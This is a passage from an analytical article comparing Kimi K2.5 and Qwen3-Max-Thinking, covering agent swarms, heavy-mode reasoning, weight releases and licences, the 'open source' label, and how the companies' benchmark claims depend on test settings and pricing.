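Suppose an orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents, which take 20, 30 and 40 steps, and then one more step to finish. The first stage counts as 1 + 40 critical steps and the second as 1, so the run has 42 critical steps and 92 total steps. The table compares this run with two variations.

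| Sub-agents' steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 and 40 | 42 | 92 |
| 30, 30 and 30 | 32 | 92 |
| 20, 30, 40 and another 40 that repeat earlier work | 42 | 132 |

With an even split, the run takes 32 critical steps instead of 42, but the total stays at 92, so the user waits less for about the same amount of computation. Moonshot wanted to encourage this behaviour, in which the orchestrator gains by shortening the longest job rather than simply adding sub-agents.

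The last row shows a weakness in the critical-steps measure. A fourth sub-agent that only repeats another's work adds 40 steps to the total but doesn't change the critical steps. Moonshot correctly writes that excess sub-agents bring little benefit under this measure, but they also carry no penalty, even though running them costs money. Zhang's estimate of the cost of a run adds up the tokens and tool calls of all the sub-agents, whereas critical steps include only the slowest in each group.

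### Moonshot's results

Moonshot AI compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and in WideSearch they fill in tables from many pages. The third benchmark is Moonshot's own and covers open web searches, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

| Benchmark | K2.5 swarm | K2.5 single agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
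|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 77.9 |
| WideSearch | 79.0 | 72.7 | 76.2 | not tested |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 58.3 | 41.6 | 45.8 | not tested |

Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, which looks like its strongest result among the public benchmarks, probably comes from the extra room for text. In the single-agent run, Moonshot counted a task as failed if it filled the model's context. In another run, the single agent discarded its earlier history whenever the context became too full, and it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The swarm's half-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro means little, because Moonshot ran BrowseComp only once.

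The 6.3-point gain on WideSearch is an average over four runs, so it is less likely to be luck. But the single agent again had no way to handle a full context, which may explain some of the gain. Moonshot also gave the swarm and the single agent different written instructions. The comparison therefore measures the whole setup, not just the effect of working in parallel. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), an academic project with a much smaller model, made a fairer comparison by training a separate single agent on the same data and tools and allowing it more turns to make up for having no sub-agents.

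K2.5's score of 79.0 is an item-level F1 score, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of required items that the agent found. A table with errors can still earn most of the credit, so the score does not mean that K2.5 completed 79% of the tables. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) reports the same kinds of score on 228 tables from Korean sources. The strongest model overall, GPT-5.5, scored 92.8 by item and 53.7 by complete row, but only 19.3% of its tables were entirely correct. Moonshot published only the item-level figure for K2.5.

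The claim that the swarm is up to 4.5 times faster also comes from WideSearch. Moonshot measured how long each arrangement needed to reach a given score. The single agent took about three times as long as the swarm to reach 30% (1.8 units of time against 0.6) and about 4.5 times as long to reach 70% (more than 7 units against about 1.6). The swarm therefore saved the most time where the task required the most searching.

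It is less clear whether the figures measure time or steps. The technical report presents them as execution time, but Moonshot AI wrote in its launch announcement that the swarm cut critical steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5, "translating to" a similar saving in time. The two savings can differ because some steps take longer than others. A slow website delays the whole group, and a hundred sub-agents may have to wait for free hardware on a busy service. The announcement also mentions an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the swarm five times as fast, but it does not describe those tests.

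All these results come from Moonshot, on tasks that divide easily into independent parts. The company published no figures for total tokens or cost, as *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* pointed out. The cost could be high, since on BrowseComp the orchestrator had at most 15 steps but each sub-agent could take up to 100.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers have tested K2.5 as an orchestrator, though not in Moonshot's own swarm. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same software and the same pool of sub-agents, six smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance. The orchestrator could only divide the task, choose sub-agents and combine their results, and could not use tools or answer by itself. The test has eight kinds of task with 50 examples each.

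| Task | K2.5 | Best of the ten | K2.5's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 57.1 | 83.0 | 8 |
| Downloading sets of files | 36.5 | 87.8 | 8 |
| Questions about many documents | 22.5 | 48.8 | 9 |
| Reviewing papers from several viewpoints | 76.5 | 81.4 | joint 6 |
| Finding the cause of software failures | 8.8 | 10.0 | 2 |
| Treasure hunt on a hidden map | 8.3 | 10.3 | 2 |
| Writing long surveys | 40.7 | 58.7 | 5 |
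| WideSearch tables | 12.1 | 38.7 | 9 |
| Average | 32.8 | 50.5 | 9 |

K2.5 came second to GPT-5.4 on the two tasks that depend most on giving sub-agents different roles. It did poorly on file downloads and WideSearch, although Moonshot had trained it on these kinds of work. It scored 12.1 on a sample of WideSearch, compared with Moonshot's 79.0 on the same item-level measure.

Weaker sub-agents and the ban on tools must account for part of that fall, since no orchestrator in the test scored above 39. They cannot explain why K2.5 did so much worse than Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which scored 35.2 under the same conditions. A likely reason is that K2.5 learned to direct copies of itself through Moonshot's own tools, and that this skill transfers badly to other software and unfamiliar sub-agents. The test suggests that K2.5 may perform worse as an orchestrator in other systems, though it does not prove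 Moonshot's figure wrong.

Gao and colleagues also measured parallel work. K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, as one would expect from its training. But Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, with only a moderate number of sub-agents, and K2.5 saved no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Starting many sub-agents is of limited use if they repeat each other's work or the orchestrator has to wait for one of them.

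The same study tested whether a swarm does better only because it uses more computation. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the researchers let a single agent keep revising its answer until it had cost as much as the swarm. The swarm still did better on three of four tasks, including WideSearch. On long surveys, the swarm scored 40.5 and the single agent 31.3. This supports Moonshot's general idea that dividing the work helps in itself, although the swarm in this test could also use models from five other companies.

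*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, focuses on the cost of delegation. It used 166 office and research tasks to compare single agents with agents that could delegate, and measured success, critical steps and the price of the computation. The test was built on Kimi Code, Moonshot's programming tool, and included K2.5's successor, Kimi K3, but not K2.5 itself.

In one experiment, the researchers gave DeepSeek's V4-Flash a nearly ideal plan for when and what to delegate in each task. It solved about as many tasks as it did alone. By the study's formulas, it needed about 13% fewer critical steps on the tasks it solved, but cost more than three times as much. That reduction in steps is far short of a 4.5-fold speedup, probably because office tasks have more steps that must be done in order than WideSearch does.

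Delegation raised the cost for almost every model. Most of the open-weight models solved more tasks with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 solved fewer. Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues found 625 cases in which the delegation setup helped and 703 in which it hurt. In 305 of the helpful cases, the main agent did all the work itself. The different instructions alone seem to have changed how it approached the task, which is a reason for caution about Moonshot's own comparison too.

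Kimi K3 was the only model to improve on success, critical steps and cost together. With delegation available, it solved 10.2 percentage points more of the tasks over the whole test and cost 40 cents less per task. It used sub-agents unusually rarely, in only 57 of the 166 tasks, and worked alone in half of the tasks where the researchers thought delegation would help. Moonshot had been raising the maximum size of its swarms. K2.6, the version between K2.5 and K3, allowed up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, according to Zhang.

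## How Qwen3-Max-Thinking works, and which of the models were open

Alibaba disclosed much less about Qwen3-Max-Thinking than Moonshot did about Kimi K2.5. Its main account is Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits*, which it also asks researchers to cite. Alibaba explains in the post how the model uses tools and how it can apply more computation to hard questions, but gives no figures for training data, chips or cost.

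Alibaba Cloud gave the model's size as over a trillion parameters in a shorter news item. The Decoder reported the figure of 36 trillion training tokens in September 2025 for Qwen3-Max, the model that Alibaba upgraded in January. Alibaba did not repeat that figure in either January post, and it probably covers only the general training that Alibaba had finished by September.

Alibaba credits the improvement to more parameters and to extensive reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-Max already had more than a trillion parameters in September, so most of the progress since then probably came from reinforcement learning.

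Qwen3-Max-Thinking is very likely a mixture of experts, like K2.5. Qwen3-Max kept the architecture of the smaller Qwen3 models, and the post *Just Scale it* (Qwen, 2025) cited a paper on training mixture-of-experts models. In January, Alibaba did not say how many parameters the model uses for each token, so outsiders cannot estimate its running cost as they can for K2.5.

### Automatic use of tools

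Qwen3-Max-Thinking has three tools in Alibaba's chat service: web search, a memory for personalising answers, and a code interpreter for calculations. It chooses which to use during the conversation, whereas users of earlier versions had to choose the tools before each task.

Alibaba taught the model to do this in two steps. It first fine-tuned the model on tool use, then trained it further on varied tasks with feedback from fixed rules and from a model. Moonshot had used both kinds of feedback for Kimi K2.

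Alibaba says search and memory reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, but published no measurements of this. Tools did raise the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, from 30.2 to 49.8. That doesn't show how well the model judges when it needs a tool, since a search is nearly always worth trying on such an exam.

### Working in rounds

Test-time scaling improves answers by using more computation when the model runs. A common method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times in parallel and combine the attempts, for instance by taking the most frequent answer. Another is to generate many answers and pick the best. VentureBeat's *Qwen3-Max Thinking beats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam* gives the example of choosing from perhaps 100. Alibaba objects that additional parallel attempts often repeat the same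 reasoning.

Its alternative, called heavy mode, works in rounds. The model first makes a limited number of attempts at the problem, then extracts the main findings, a step that Alibaba calls "take-experience". In the next round it starts from these findings, accepts what is settled and works on what is still uncertain. It then updates the findings and repeats the process.

Suppose each attempt takes 20,000 tokens and the model may use 320,000 in all. It could make 16 attempts in parallel, but none of them could use what the others found. If the first half of the solution is routine, the model would work it out 16 times. It could instead work in rounds of four attempts. If the first four agree on everything except one difficult case, the remaining 12 can concentrate on that case.

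The notes also save space. Before the last round in this example, the full text of the earlier attempts would take 240,000 tokens, while notes on them might take a few thousand. These numbers are illustrative, because Alibaba does not disclose how many attempts or rounds the model makes, or how it decides to stop.

Working in rounds probably makes the user wait longer for the same number of tokens, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes, while parallel attempts can run at the same time. A mistake in the notes can also mislead every later attempt.

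Alibaba compared heavy mode with parallel attempts using roughly the same number of tokens. The first column of scores below comes from its main results table, which appears to list the model's scores without either method.

| Benchmark | Ordinary use | Parallel attempts | Heavy mode | Gain over parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87.4 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 2.5 |
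| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.2 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 3.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 83.9 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 2.0 |

Heavy mode beat parallel attempts alone on all five tests, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. But on every test except LiveCodeBench, parallel attempts alone accounted for more than half of heavy mode's improvement over ordinary use. On IMO-AnswerBench, for example, they added 5.6 points and heavy mode added another 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using more computation, and a smaller part from organising it in rounds.

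The smaller part is still useful, since heavy mode removed about a quarter of the GPQA errors that remained with parallel attempts. However, Alibaba gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell how reliable a two-point gain is. It also doesn't report how many more tokens heavy mode uses than a single answer.

*Think Twice*, a paper from March 2025, had already shown that models were more accurate on several benchmarks when they refined their reasoning over multiple rounds. Alibaba puts more emphasis on the notes, which let the model draw on more of its earlier work within the same context.

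It is unclear whether customers could use heavy mode at launch. Alibaba said the automatic tools were available in its chat service, and it showed programmers how to turn on ordinary thinking through the API but gave no such instructions for heavy mode.

### What each company released

| | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Not published |
| Base weights | Not published | Not published |
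| Training data | Not published | Not published |
| Training code | Not published | Not published |
| Account of the training | Technical report | Launch post |
| Ways to use it | Download, Moonshot's services, other hosting companies | Alibaba's services, some resellers |

Base weights are a model's weights after its general training, before the developer fine-tunes it to answer questions and use tools. Researchers can compare them with the final weights to see what fine-tuning changed, and companies may prefer them as a starting point for their own versions. Moonshot AI's official K2.5 collection on Hugging Face contains only the final model and the technical report.

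The published weights are also compressed, which makes the model cheaper to run. According to Moonshot AI's model card, a short description that accompanies the download, K2.5 uses the same 4-bit format as K2 Thinking. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which is most of the 595-gigabyte download.

At launch, K2.5 accepted video only through Moonshot's own API, not in downloaded copies. Other companies hosting the model can also set it up incorrectly, so Moonshot published a tool for checking their services and recommended its own API to anyone who wanted to reproduce its benchmark results.

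Alibaba made it easy for programmers to switch to Qwen3-Max-Thinking by accepting requests in the formats used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They could also run the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Outside hosting companies such as DeepInfra offered access too, but since nobody could download the weights, they must have depended on Alibaba's cooperation.

### The licence for Kimi K2.5

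Moonshot released K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a common software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a program, provided they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot added one condition for large businesses. A commenter quoted it on the day of the release on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

The condition requires companies to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the user interface of any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue. It also covers models derived from K2.5, so a company cannot avoid it by training the model further and renaming it. Moonshot does not require companies to pay or seek its permission. The licence for Kimi K2 had the same clause, with the older model's name.

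Moonshot set stricter licence terms for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in late July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that companies that sell access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if they and their affiliates have more than US$20 million in revenue over twelve months. K2.5's licence sets its threshold at US$20 million in a single month, and companies that exceed it only have to display the model's name.

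### The dispute over "open source"

Moonshot called K2.5 open-source in its announcement, model card and technical report, although in the report it also specified that it was releasing the "post-trained" model. Critics object that calling the model open-source stretches the term. Open-source software comes with its source code, which programmers write and can use to rebuild the program. A model's weights are the result of training, and someone who has them can alter the model but cannot repeat or inspect that training.

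The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. K2.5 would not qualify, because Moonshot withheld the training code and described the data only by category. But OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition failed to gain support and that the meaning of "open source" in AI remains unresolved. OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, sees more promise in assessing each part of a model separately.

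Academics and volunteers at Radboud University in the Netherlands compile the European Open Source AI Index. They treat openness as a matter of degree and regard weights as "the most inscrutable component" of a model.

For K2.5, the index's researchers found the final weights, a technical report, a model card and enough information about the architecture. They found no base weights or code in Moonshot AI's public repository for the model, and they list no training data.

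K2.5 ranked 82nd of 123 entries in the European Open Source AI Index in August 2026. The list appears to run from most to least open, since the last entry is Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton that the index's team had called its least open addition. K2.5 ranked below DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 but above Zhipu's GLM, MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen family. Small differences in rank mean little, because many neighbouring entries are probably tied, as they are listed in reverse alphabetical order.

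Companies outside China also publish weights but little else. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its openness index in December 2025, no model received the full score. The firm counted Kimi K2, MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek V3.2 among the leading open-weight models and found that developers rarely released their data and methods. It gave OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a prominent example of this.

The missing data matters most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. Tech Policy Press' *Open Washing Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, which discusses Kimi K3, describes a student who asks about history and gets an answer that leaves out key events. The events may have been missing from the training data, or the developer may have removed them or suppressed them later. With the weights, outsiders can test what a model avoids and compare it with other models,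 but without the data they usually cannot tell why it avoids those things.

For many users, the weights matter more than the data, because few organisations could afford to retrain a trillion-parameter model even if they had the data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that once the weights are public, competition between hosting companies can lower prices, and customers can choose a host that keeps none of their data. These are real advantages over a proprietary model, and the term "open-weight" covers them without suggesting that the training is open too.

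Moonshot later adopted the term "open weight". Willison noted that the company consistently used it for K3 in its own materials and did not describe the new licence as open source. Alibaba still uses the older label, "open source". In August it described Qwen as the world's most-downloaded open-source model family, with more than 3 billion downloads, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. That description can mislead, because the Qwen name also covers proprietary models such as Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

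### Alibaba's later choices

Alibaba has usually published its smaller models and sold access to the largest. The table combines the dated list of open releases from Qwen with the main proprietary models.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5, in eight sizes from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters | Open |
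| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, with 27 and 35 billion parameters | Open |
| Before August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, for a text-only version |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Qwen3.8-Max was the first open-weight model in the Max line, which began in January 2025. Alibaba (2026) announced the 2.4-trillion-parameter model on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week. Moonshot had published K3's weights days earlier, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents Alibaba's release as a response to K3. That is plausible, since Moonshot and Zhipu had been competing for the lead among open-weight models while Alibaba kept its best models closed, but the evidence is mostly the timing.

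The downloadable version was less capable than the hosted one Alibaba sold. According to Qwen's model card, customers of the hosted version can send images and turn reasoning off, neither of which the downloadable version allows. The hosted version also accepts a million tokens by default, compared with about 262,000 for the downloadable one, a limit users can extend.

Alibaba attached conditions similar to Moonshot's. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to it, or sell work assistants built on it, need a separate licence once their revenue exceeds US$50 million in twelve months. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, with its full capabilities under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such thresholds.

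Three months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Qwen4-Max has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so size alone does not explain the decision. Alibaba may have wanted to protect its income from the hosted model, though it gave no reason in the launch coverage. The Chinese business news site TMTPost reported in *阿里正式发布Qwen4* that smaller and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases.

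## The benchmark results the companies published

In January 2026, Moonshot AI and Alibaba each published a table comparing its new model with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading American models. Newer models have since beaten these scores.

Five benchmarks matter most for the companies' claims:

- Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level questions, with or without tools such as web search.
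- SWE-Bench Verified: 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which the model must fix by changing the code.
- BrowseComp: web searches for obscure facts.
- GPQA-Diamond: 198 multiple-choice science questions.
- Arena-Hard v2: difficult user requests, for which another language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer.

The first four benchmarks are graded against correct answers or with software tests. An Arena-Hard score shows how often the judging model preferred an answer, so it partly reflects that model's preferences. Sources also classify the benchmark differently. Alibaba lists it under instruction following and alignment with human preferences, while VentureBeat reported it as a coding result.

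The table combines the two companies' figures. Where they give different scores for an American model, Moonshot's comes first.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.1 | 30.2 | 34.5 / 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 49.8 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.6 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
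| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.7 / 87.4 | 89.3 / 89.5 | 90.1 / 89.8 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 95.4 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 92.9 / – | 97.3 / 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 81.8 | 83.9 | 86.3 | 78.5 / 84.0 | 83.1 / 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 85.0 | 85.9 | – / 87.7 | 82.2 / 84.8 | 87.4 / 90.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
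| BrowseComp, single agent | 60.6 | – | 65.8 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | – | 90.2 | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | – | 67.7 | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
| Vita Bench (simulated everyday errands) | – | 40.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 |

### Wins and losses

On Humanity's Last Exam, both Chinese models beat all three American ones with tools but trailed all three without them. K2.5 led GPT-5.2 by 4.7 points with tools and trailed it by 4.4 without. Its advantage therefore came from finding and using information rather than from stored knowledge. The SimpleQA Verified results in Moonshot's table support this. On that test of short factual questions, K2.5 scored 36.9 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1.

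Moonshot's full table shows a similar pattern. The count below leaves out the swarm results and treats runs with and without tools as separate results.

| Kind of test | Results | K2.5 ahead of every American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reasoning and long texts | 10 | 1 |
| Programming | 9 | 0 |
| Web search | 6 | 4 |
| Images and video | 21 | 9 |
| Computer use and office work | 3 | 0 |

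K2.5 was strongest at search and vision, where Moonshot had concentrated its new training. In programming it was usually close behind the leader. On SWE-Bench Verified, it trailed Opus 4.5 by 4.1 points, or about 20 of the 500 problems, and led Gemini 3 Pro by three problems.

Moonshot AI also called K2.5 the strongest open-source model for coding. K2.5 beat DeepSeek V3.2 on all eight programming tests for which Moonshot gives both scores. But Moonshot's table has no results for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 or any MiniMax model, so it can't establish that K2.5 is the strongest.

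Alibaba wrote that Qwen3-Max-Thinking performed comparably to the leading American models on 19 benchmarks. It came first on four of them: Arena-Hard v2, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a Chinese-language knowledge test called C-Eval, and the November 2025 HMMT, for which Alibaba Cloud gives no GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 score. Against each rival separately, it lost more often than it won:

| Qwen3-Max-Thinking against | Ahead | Behind |
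|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 11 |

"Comparable" fairly describes most of these results, since many of the gaps were only a few points, but it fits the tool-use tests less well. Qwen trailed Opus 4.5 by 9.8 points on BFCL-V4 and by 15.4 on Vita Bench, where models handle tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. On Deep Planning, another tool-use test, Qwen scored 28.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 44.6. These weaknesses are important because Alibaba was advertising the model's ability to choose its own tools.

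The two Chinese models were almost level. On the eight benchmarks in the first table with scores for both, each led on four, and Qwen also led on the November 2025 HMMT, by 94.7 to 91.1. One of Qwen's leads, 0.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, probably depends on which questions each model answered. K2.5's score of 30.1 includes questions with images, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking accepts only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). On the text questions alone, K2.5 scored 31.5 without tools and 51.8 with them.

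### How much help each model had

A benchmark fixes the tasks, but the tester chooses many of the settings, such as which tools the model has, how long it can work and what instructions it receives. Developers usually tune these settings for their own model. Moonshot published more of its settings than most developers, so readers can see where they affect the scores.

The effect of the test setting is clearest on BrowseComp, where it determined whether K2.5 scored above or below the 65.8 that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.2. K2.5 scored 60.6 when every search that filled its context counted as a failure, and 74.9 when it could discard earlier history. Moonshot described the higher score as substantially better than GPT-5.2's.

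The same kind of help raised the scores of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro even more, from below 38 to between 57 and 60. K2.5 was well ahead of both with or without it, so its lead over them is more convincing than its lead over GPT-5.2. OpenAI's figure comes from a different search system. *Introducing GPT-5.4* explains that OpenAI tested its models with ChatGPT's search tool and blocked websites known to contain the answers.

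Moonshot also helped K2.5 manage its context on Humanity's Last Exam with tools by removing all tool results except the latest, but keeping the model's reasoning, once the context passed a certain length. It told K2.5 that each problem was very difficult and that it must use tools. Moonshot took the American models' scores from public sources, so they came from other set-ups. It left GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, out of the comparison. OpenAI reported a score of 50.0 for that model on this test, 0.2 points below K2.5's.

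Alibaba's comparison with Gemini 3 Pro has a similar problem. Alibaba wrote that extra computation let Qwen surpass Gemini on key reasoning benchmarks. On GPQA, for example, Qwen's heavy mode scored 92.8 and Gemini 91.9. But heavy mode makes several attempts at each problem, and Alibaba compared those results with Gemini's ordinary scores. Even in heavy mode, Qwen scored 36.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, a point below Gemini.

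### Moonshot's own coding framework

Moonshot tested K2.5 on SWE-Bench Verified using its own software, which let the model run commands, create and view files, insert or replace text, and submit its answer. Moonshot tailored the instructions to this kind of work and averaged the scores from five runs.

K2.5 got its best score on this test with its thinking mode turned off, and Moonshot published that score. The American models' scores again come from public sources. Their developers also had good reason to choose favorable settings, so the comparison is roughly between each model's best results.

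Small changes to the prompt can matter when scores are this close. With Anthropic's standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench, but with an adjusted prompt it scored 81.42, slightly above Opus 4.5's 80.9, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. This effect is too small to explain K2.5's 4.1-point deficit, but it could easily reverse its 0.6-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

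The choice of framework made a much larger difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. Moonshot lists GPT-5.2 at 54.0, while OpenAI gives 62.2 and R&D World reports 64.7. K2.5 scored 50.8, which is 3, 11 or 14 points behind, depending on the source. The testers probably used different agent software. Moonshot ran K2.5 on the benchmark's default software and had to turn off thinking mode because the two were incompatible in how they managed context. K2.5 might therefore also have scored higher with different software.

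### Scores that Moonshot measured for its rivals

When Moonshot found no public score for a competitor's model, it ran the test itself and marked the result with an asterisk. But a company has less reason to find the best settings for a rival's model than for its own.

Alibaba's table provides a rough check on seven of the scores that Moonshot measured for American models. Moonshot's figure is lower in all seven cases, mostly by less than a point. The exceptions are LiveCodeBench, where Moonshot's scores for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are about 3 points lower, and IMO-AnswerBench, where its score for Opus 4.5 is 5.5 points lower.

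Two results reverse if Alibaba's scores for the rival models replace Moonshot's. On IMO-AnswerBench, K2.5's 81.8 beats the 78.5 that Moonshot reported for Opus 4.5, but not the 84.0 that Alibaba reported. On MMLU-Pro, K2.5 beats GPT-5.2 only by Moonshot's figure. Seven scores are too few to establish a bias, and Alibaba's numbers are not necessarily more accurate, but the differences show that a lead of 2 or 3 points over a model the company retested itself is not reliable.

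The strangest result is on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Moonshot measured 63.3% for K2.5 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In March, OpenAI published a score of 47.3% for GPT-5.2, which would reduce K2.5's lead from nearly 55 points to 16.

Moonshot does not explain GPT-5.2's low score of 8.6%. Its test gave each model the three most recent screenshots and required mouse and keyboard commands in a set format. GPT-5.2 may have had trouble with the format or with finding exact positions in the images. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified just by keeping the screenshots at their original resolution. A model that could not locate buttons accurately would fail most tasks, so the low score is probably due more to the set-up than to GPT-5.2's ability.

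Technical failures also lowered GPT-5.2's scores on images and video. In about 10% of cases the model returned nothing after three retries. Moonshot counted these cases as wrong answers and acknowledged that the resulting scores probably understate the model's ability.

On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, K2.5 scored 90.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 82.8. If a tenth of GPT-5.2's answers were missing and counted as wrong, it got 92.0% of the rest right. That would put it ahead of K2.5, assuming the missing questions were of average difficulty. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the same correction raises GPT-5.2 from 80.7 to 89.7, still below K2.5's 92.3. These are estimates, since the true failure rate on each test may have been higher or lower.

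Moonshot skipped some costly tests of GPT-5.2, including WideSearch, because it could not get stable access to the model. Some of K2.5's nine wins on vision benchmarks therefore rest on weak comparisons. Moonshot itself measured 16 of the 21 Opus 4.5 scores in the vision group.

Moonshot's private tests are even harder to assess because nobody outside the company can repeat them. It reported that K2.5 improved on K2 Thinking by 59.3% in a test of office documents and by 24.3% in a test of general agent work.

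### "A fraction of the cost"

Moonshot wrote that K2.5 delivered "strong performance at a fraction of the cost" on Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SWE-Bench Verified. It did not claim equal performance, but some readers went further. Saoud Rizwan, in a post quoted on LessWrong, described K2.5 as beating Opus 4.5 on benchmarks at an eighth of the price.

The one-eighth figure comes from the developers' list prices. Per million tokens, K2.5 cost $0.60 for input and $3 for output, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, and Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. A user's bill also depends on how many tokens the model needs. The last column below shows what Artificial Analysis spent running its whole set of tests on each model.

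| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | under $75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $371 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, short inputs | $1.20 | $6.00 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, inputs up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $12.00 | $988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $1,510 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $2,322 |

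The costs of testing the American models come from The Decoder's article on version 4.0 of this test set. The K2.5 figure comes from Artificial Analysis, which also found that K2.5 cost more than five times as much to run as DeepSeek V3.2.

Running the tests on K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as on Opus 4.5, although its list prices were about an eighth as high. K2.5 wrote 89 million tokens during the tests, while Opus 4.5 wrote about 29 million. The figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which reports that Opus 4.6 wrote 58 million, twice as many as Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had much lower list prices than Opus 4.5 but cost 50% more to test.

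Moonshot's own token counts allow a more detailed comparison with Gemini 3 Pro. Problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition are only a few lines long, so the cost of each is roughly the average number of output tokens times their price:

K2.5: 25,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.075

Gemini 3 Pro: 15,000 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.18

Gemini's output price is four times K2.5's, but its answers cost only 2.4 times as much. The same calculation gives similar results for the other tests.

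| Benchmark | K2.5 score | Gemini 3 Pro score | K2.5 tokens | Gemini 3 Pro tokens | K2.5 output cost | Gemini 3 Pro output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
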